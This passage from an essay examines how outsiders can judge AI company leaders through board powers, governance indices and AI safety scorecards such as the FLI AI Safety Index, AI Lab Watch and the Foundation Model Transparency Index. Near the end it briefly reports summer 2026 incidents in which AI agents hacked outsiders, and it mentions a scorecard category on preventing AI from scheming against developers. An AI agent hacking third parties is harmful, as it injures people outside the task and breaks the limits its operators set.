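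The directors had also lacked information. Toner, who later testified at the Musk trial, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board might not have learned of a dangerous release in time to stop it.

The crisis wasn't a clear test of whether commercial pressure defeats safety oversight, though people often cite it as proof. According to Fortune, safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for Altman's dismissal. But a law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It blamed a breakdown of trust, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The new board had an interest in that finding, but the old directors' public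 statement had not mentioned a dangerous model either. A board that asked staff to accept a three-month delay, and explained why, might have got much more support than one that removed a popular chief executive without giving reasons.

The crisis is weak evidence about whether Altman puts the common good ahead of winning. An ambitious leader would fight to get his job back, and so would one who believed the company would be less careful without him. Altman's fight to return counts more heavily against his statement that the board's power to fire him was important. If he had accepted the dismissal and asked the staff to stay, he would have given up a great deal of power on principle, which very few selfish leaders would do. But few public-spirited leaders would do it either, so the fact that he didn't is little evidence that he is selfish.

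He did make some concessions. He returned without a board seat and accepted the investigation, and he regained the seat in March 2024 when the investigation ended. The board therefore had enough power to win these concessions, although it couldn't keep him out.

### What happened when economists scored governance

Economists have tried to score ordinary companies on arrangements like these. In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied about 1,500 large American companies in the 1990s. They listed 24 provisions affecting how easily shareholders could control or replace managers, and gave each company one point for every provision that weakened shareholders.

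A company got a point, for example, for a staggered board, where only some of the directors face election each year, and another for a "golden parachute", a large payout to executives if the company is taken over. Secret ballots and cumulative voting help shareholders, so a company got a point for each of these it lacked. Counting every provision equally kept the index simple and easy to reproduce, but the 24 provisions are unlikely to matter equally.

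Gompers and colleagues then compared the companies with the strongest shareholder rights, those scoring 5 or less, with the companies scoring 14 or more. A dollar invested in the first group in September 1990 grew to $7.07 by the end of 1999, compared with $3.39 in the second group. After they adjusted for differences such as company size, the gap was 8.5% a year, based on information an investor could look up in a reference book.

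Later studies cast doubt on the result. John Core, Wayne Guay and Tjomme Rusticus (2006) confirmed that companies with weak shareholder rights made lower profits, but found that stock analysts had expected this. If investors had expected it too, bad governance couldn't explain why the shares did so badly. Shane Johnson, Theodore Moorman and Sorin Sorescu (2009) found that the two groups differed in their mix of industries, and that the gap vanished when they compared companies with close industry peers. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Charles Wang (2013) found no gap in the years after 2001 and argued that investors had learned to price governance correctly.

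The scores were part of the problem. Bebchuk, Cohen and Allen Ferrell (2009) traced the index's relationship with company value to six of the 24 provisions. Hundreds of studies had used the index by the time Jens Frankenreiter and colleagues checked it against companies' original charters in *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (2021). They found an error rate of more than 80%, and correcting the errors made the link with returns much weaker.

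*The Promise and Peril of Corporate Governance Indices* (Sanjai Bhagat, Brian Bolton and Roberta Romano, 2008) explains why a better list would probably not solve the problem. It found no consistent relationship between governance indices and performance, and concluded that the best arrangement depends on the company's circumstances. One check can also substitute for another. A company with a large, watchful shareholder may not need a very independent board, but it scores lower without one on an index that adds up provisions.

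An AI governance index that counts oversight bodies could give a higher score to a company with weaker oversight. Suppose one company has a single body that would stop a dangerous release 60% of the time, and another has four bodies that would each stop it 10% of the time. If the four act independently, the chance that at least one stops the release is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If all four rely on the same report from management, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the chance could be as low as 10%. The index would still score the second company four times as high as the first.

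Anyone building an AI index would also have to decide which provisions are good. Gompers and colleagues counted a staggered board against a company because it protects directors from shareholders. Anthropic will get one when the founders' special share disappears, and that protection would be useful if shareholders pressed for a reckless launch. Gompers and colleagues also left out companies with more than one class of voting stock because their arrangements varied too much to compare. That rule would have excluded Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta.

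### Powers that nobody uses

A scorer can read what powers a charter grants but can't easily tell whether anyone would use them. If a trust has never overruled a chief executive, its members may be timid, or the trust may be working as intended because the chief executive knows what they would object to and avoids it.

The absence of a public overruling is therefore only weak evidence that a check is useless. Suppose a strong trust would have a 20% chance of publicly overruling the leaders in any year, while a weak one never would. An outsider who starts out 50% confident that the trust is strong should lower that to 34% after three years without a public overruling, and to 10% after ten.

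A body with strong formal independence can also use its power and still lose to the company's owner. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. Jesse Fried, whose work with Reiter compares that arrangement with the AI companies', told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much they hurt Unilever, and were hard to remove. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Seven American states divested almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in response. Unilever then overrode the board's objections and sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territories.

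Outsiders could learn more from smaller disagreements than from waiting for another crisis. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee could each publish, perhaps a year afterward, how many times they asked for more tests or a delay, and how many times the company complied. They could also report whether they have their own staff and lawyers, and whether employees can contact them without going through management. A trust that made 12 requests and had 9 granted would look much more like a working check on the company than one that made none. Once the figures affected a company's reputation, trustees and executives could arrange harmless requests to improve them, so the reports would need to describe what each request was about.

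### Good checks and good motives

The best reason to judge companies by the checks on their leaders is that good checks don't depend on good motives. A well-informed board with the power to delay a dangerous model can make even a leader who cares only about winning wait. Checks also outlast the people they restrain, which matters because nobody knows who will run these companies in five years. A citizen might reasonably prefer a selfish chief executive with a strong board to a selfless one without, because the selfless one could be wrong or be replaced.

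Good checks on a chief executive's power are poor evidence about the executive, who may have inherited them or accepted them because attorneys general or recruits demanded it. OpenAI's foundation kept control of the company in 2025 after months of pressure from state officials and critics, so outsiders can infer little from the foundation's present powers about what Altman would have chosen.

Founders also have a serious argument for keeping control, which is that investors may care less about the public than they do. Suppose a delay would lose the company 40 and spare the public harm worth 100. A founder who weights the public's interests half as heavily as the company's would value that benefit at 50 and delay. Investors who weight them a tenth as heavily would value it at 10 and launch, so handing them control would make the public worse off. A founder may also fear a hostile buyer, or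 directors who know too little about AI to recognise a real danger. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares just because it has a duty to the public, and investors who would do that can't be assumed to protect the common good.

Anthropic's special share fits this argument fairly well because it took power mainly from public shareholders and left the trust's four board seats unchanged. But any founder who wants to keep control could make the same argument. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, could use it to defend his control of most of the votes at Meta, which has no equivalent of the trust.

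A founder's fear of greedy investors justifies keeping power from investors, but not from people who own no shares. Outsiders could therefore ask whether the founder would accept a veto that can only delay releases. For example, a group of trustees might have the right to postpone any release for 60 days, but not to order one or change the company's strategy. Greedy investors could not use such a veto, so a founder who feared only them would have little to lose by granting it.

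A leader who believes a careful company must stay in front would still have a public-spirited reason to hesitate before giving trustees a veto over major releases, because a mistaken veto could let a worse rival win. Requiring the trustees to renew each veto every two weeks and publish their reasons could reduce that danger. Anthropic already gives its trust a veto over risk reports that rely heavily on what rivals are doing. Extending that veto to every major release would take much more power from Amodei than the trust's other rights do. His response to that proposal would be better evidence of whether he puts the common good ahead of winning than the number of board seats the trust can fill.

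## Scorecards that combine many indicators

Safety budgets, delayed releases, promises and board seats are all weak evidence of a leader's orientation. Combining many such indicators into one score reduces error much less when their errors are related, as they are when a company publishes little and so looks bad on many indicators at once. If 37 indicators had equal random error and their errors were unrelated, their average would have only about 16% as much error as a single indicator (1/√37). If the errors of any two indicators had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 72%, and even a thousand indicators would only reduce it to 71%.

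### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index in July. The index covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence on each company and sent it to seven experts, who gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. It set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. It converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, averaged them to get a score for each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

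The institute also sent the companies a survey about things they rarely publish, such as protections for whistleblowers.

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
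| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps reviewers find more good practice, and it is one of the 37 indicators. xAI had answered the previous survey but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The drop may have had other causes, since this edition also added indicators for safety incidents and military use.

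Averaging the domains equally can give more weight to indicators in domains that have fewer of them. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers treated the indicators within each domain as equally important, each governance indicator would make up 1/24 of the total and each information-sharing indicator 1/60. A company's legal structure would then count two and a half times as much as its record of reporting serious incidents to governments.

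The panel also compared what leaders say with what their companies do, and found that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This gap is better evidence about some leaders than others. Reviewers contrasted Demis Hassabis's public messages with Google's largely uncooperative approach to policy, but Hassabis does not run Google's lobbying. Musk controls xAI, so the company's silence on most policy questions is better evidence about him.

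Some of the evidence also makes Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand harder to interpret. Reviewers credited the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision. An index that records both the refusal and the reported link to the strike is fairer than a company's own list of its sacrifices.

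The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It also says it often can't tell whether a company has a bad safety strategy or has just published little about it. It did not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this, and it says the index may undervalue safety culture. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June, so its scores don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in, the training pauses or the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

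The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the scorecard, also campaigns on AI. Its home page describes its work as "Fighting for a human future" and asks visitors to take action. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A leader who cares deeply about the public but thinks a ban would backfire gets no credit on this indicator.

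Some reviewers have connections to disputes between the companies. Stuart Russell testified for Musk against OpenAI shortly before the grading began. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin compiled the list of complaints against Anthropic. But the results show no obvious sign of favouritism, since Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places and Musk's xAI failed. Outsiders can't check further because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

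### Taking out one domain

Changing an index slightly shows how much its ranking depends on the designer's choices. Readers can convert the published letter grades back to points on the institute's own scale (B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0, B− is 2.7, and so on down to 0.7 for a D−) and average them with and without the current harms domain. For example, Z.ai's grades are F, C−, D−, F, F and D, which average (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0)/6 = 0.57. Without the C− for current harms, they average 1.7/5 = 0.34.

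| Company | Published score | Average of all six letters | Average without current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

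Without current harms, xAI moves ahead of both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The top four stay in the same order.

Rounded letters only approximate the published scores. The institute seems to round down, since xAI's 0.65 became an F despite being much closer to a D−, and every average in the third column is lower than the published score. Rounding is enough to put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai.

The published totals can be used to check whether xAI would overtake Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. xAI's six domain scores must add up to 6 × 0.65 = 3.9. If its F for current harms represents a score between 0 and 0.7, its other five scores average between 0.64 and 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. xAI probably does move ahead of both, but because the ranges overlap, the published figures aren't enough to prove it.

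Whether to include current harms depends on what the index is for. xAI failed this domain partly because of reports that people used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children. A scorer who cared only about extinction might leave those reports out. They may be among the most useful evidence in the index for judging whether leaders put the common good ahead of winning, because these harms fall on strangers and not on the leaders. Unfortunately, the domain combines such incidents with scores on standard safety tests, which depend a lot on technical skill.

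### Two other scorecards

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, compiled a scorecard that was more narrowly about catastrophic risk. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Unlike the AI Safety Index, it had fixed weights:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Assessing risks | 27% |
| Preventing AI from scheming against its developers | 21% |
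| Boosting safety research | 14% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% |
| Planning | 6% |

These weights make little difference at the top. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. He kept the numbers because he thought they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot that a more cautious presentation would lose. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Anthropic's 27%, for example, could mean that the company is doing about a quarter of what it reasonably could, or that no company could meet Stein-Perlman's standard. In September 2025 he announced that he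 had stopped maintaining the site, so it doesn't cover any of the difficult decisions of 2026.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their general-purpose models. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators range from the sources of training data to whether a company has a policy for protecting whistleblowers. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

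The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since they kept only nine of the previous 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. But some companies did stop publishing things they had published before, so the changes don't explain all of the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports a drop in participation, with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to prepare a report about themselves, compared with 74% a year earlier.

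Taking part raises a company's score. After companies saw their first scores and responded, the scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, and one company gained 19. For the six companies that didn't prepare reports, including Anthropic, both the researchers and an AI agent searched for evidence. The agent found extra information on 8 to 17 indicators per company that the researchers had missed. Not all of this would have earned points, but it shows that a difference of a few points between two companies may depend on how thorough the search was.

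### Do they agree?

Six companies appear in all three scorecards, and their order is fairly similar.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Wan and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 4 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. For these six companies, the AI Safety Index has a rank correlation of 0.94 with AI Lab Watch and 0.77 with the transparency index.

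Agreement among the scorers is less impressive because they didn't work from separate evidence. For its existential safety domain, the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and added newer work. For safety frameworks, it used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though the institute's own panel did the grading. The transparency index is more independent, but it relies on much of the same published material, such as model cards and company policies. Companies that explain themselves well will therefore score higher on all three than companies that do good work without publicizing it.

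The rankings differ most on DeepSeek. It published its model's weights and scored better on transparency than Meta or xAI. It got credit for disclosing how it divides its computing power internally. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI scored any points on computing power in that edition, although outsiders want those figures to judge companies' priorities. DeepSeek gets an F on the AI Safety Index, mainly because it has published no safety framework or whistleblowing policy and little about extreme risks. Both results can be accurate because the two indexes cover different documents.

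### Ratings of corporate responsibility

Investors have used scorecards of corporate conduct for decades. Several agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, and funds use the ratings to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings from six of these agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, which assess whether a borrower will repay, have a correlation above 0.9 between agencies.

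Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' hundreds of indicators into common categories to find out why the agencies disagreed. *Scope* differs when one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying. *Measurement* differs when both count the same thing but assess it differently. One might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits workers bring. *Weights* differ when agencies disagree about how important each category is. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%.

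The AI scorecards seem to be similar. Weighting AI Lab Watch's categories equally left the top three in the same order. Removing current harms from the AI Safety Index, which changes what the index covers, probably moves xAI up two places. The weights people argue about, such as whether governance should count for 10% or 20%, may be the least important choice in designing a scorecard.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others, which suggests that the agency's overall impression of a company influenced its separate ratings. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, because the same expert can grade a company in several domains. Anthropic's letter grade is the best or tied for best in all six domains. It may be consistently better than its rivals, or a reviewer who admires its research may also grade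 its whistleblowing policy more generously. The institute could test this by having different people grade each domain with the companies' names removed, though experts would often recognise the companies anyway.

The AI scorecards agree more closely than ESG ratings do, but that isn't evidence that they are more accurate. They share sources and cover a handful of companies with very different levels of disclosure, so they are likely to agree even if they all fail to measure what matters.

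### When companies try to score well

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later phrased *Goodhart's law* as it is usually quoted today: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Safety policies likewise become weaker evidence of care once companies write them to get better grades.

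The Future of Life Institute lists ways in which companies can improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". It suggests, for example, that DeepSeek create and publicise a whistleblower policy. DeepSeek could hire a law firm to write one, answer the next survey, publish the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and file a report under the G7's voluntary scheme. If these steps raised its governance score by 1.3 points and its information-sharing score by 1.0, its overall score would rise by 2.3/6, or 0.38, from 0.47 to 0.85. DeepSeek would go from an F to a D− and overtake xAI without putting more computing power into safety research or delaying a model.

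Reviewers can partly guard against this because they also look at what companies do. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This check works less well for companies with no known cases. Reviewers disagreed about whether the absence of reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral should count in those companies' favour.

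Companies can also disclose more without showing whether their practices have improved. Wang and colleagues found that most companies published nothing that earned credit on protecting model weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft, and they say their own index prompted some of those disclosures. The companies may have strengthened their security or just described what they already had.

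A defender of scorecards can reply that it doesn't matter why a company improves. Employees can use a whistleblowing hotline that the company set up only to get a better grade, and a court may hold the company to a policy that its lawyers wrote for show. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so it would count many of these responses as success. Evidence from other industries suggests that such pressure can work. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred American companies and found that those with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others. The improvement came mainly from companies that could improve cheaply or were in highly regulated industries.

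This is a good defence of publishing scorecards, but the same pressure makes them worse evidence of motives. Meeting requirements that take power or money away from the leader would be better evidence. The institute also recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would limit Altman's discretion over future launches, so he is less likely to accept it just for a better grade.

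### What the scores measure, and how to test them

Scorecards mostly measure documented safety practice, which depends on more than a leader's orientation. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index partly because its leaders dismiss the risks of frontier AI, which may reflect how dangerous they believe AI is rather than their orientation. The institute that publishes the index says Z.ai's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation. Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because the government tells them what to do.

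Competition also affects the scores. IBM scored 95 for transparency, but it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and rivals gain less from its secrets because IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model. Its score therefore doesn't show that its leaders are more public-spirited than Anthropic's. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five placed in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one.

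A score could still be useful if it predicted how a company would behave, even if it didn't explain why. High marks alone don't establish that a score can do this. In September 2015, Volkswagen ranked first among carmakers in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index. Days later, American regulators announced that the company had fitted its diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests.

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, David Levine and Toffel, 2009) tested ratings by the agency KLD, which listed each company's environmental "strengths" and "concerns" separately. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more regulations, but strengths predicted neither. As with corporate governance indices, nobody can tell from the criteria alone whether AI scorecards work the same way. If they do, outsiders would learn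 more from a record of harm than from a long list of good policies, and adding the two together would hide the more useful information.

A similar test for AI would have to finalize the scores before the outcomes happen and use outcomes that aren't part of the scores. The AI Safety Index now includes safety incidents, so a researcher would have to remove that indicator before checking whether the rest of the index predicted later incidents.

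Good data on outcomes may be the hardest part of a scorecard to get. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors review the submissions, and coverage is skewed towards English-language media and highly visible cases. A company with a famous American chatbot would therefore have more recorded incidents than an equally careless company whose product few journalists use. Researchers would need to adjust for how many people use each product and what it can do.

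For example, the best-known incidents of the summer, in which AI agents hacked outsiders, came after the index's deadline and happened at the companies it ranked first and second. The index may be bad at predicting safety, or these companies may have had the most capable agents and been under the most scrutiny, and a count of incidents can't show which.

There are also very few companies. With nine, the rank correlation between scores and later conduct would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even a fairly useful index could easily fail the test. Repeating the test each year would help, though less than the number of scores suggests, because a company's behaviour in one year is closely related to its behaviour in the next. The index should also predict conduct better than a simple alternative, such as ranking companies by how much they publish.

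Even an index that passed this test would only have predicted safety. To find out whether it predicted orientation, researchers would need to look at what leaders do when caution would lose them money or their place in the race. They could agree in advance on what counts as such a conflict and have embedded evaluators record every one at each company over the next two years, whichever way the leader decides. They could then compare the decisions with the July 2026 scores.
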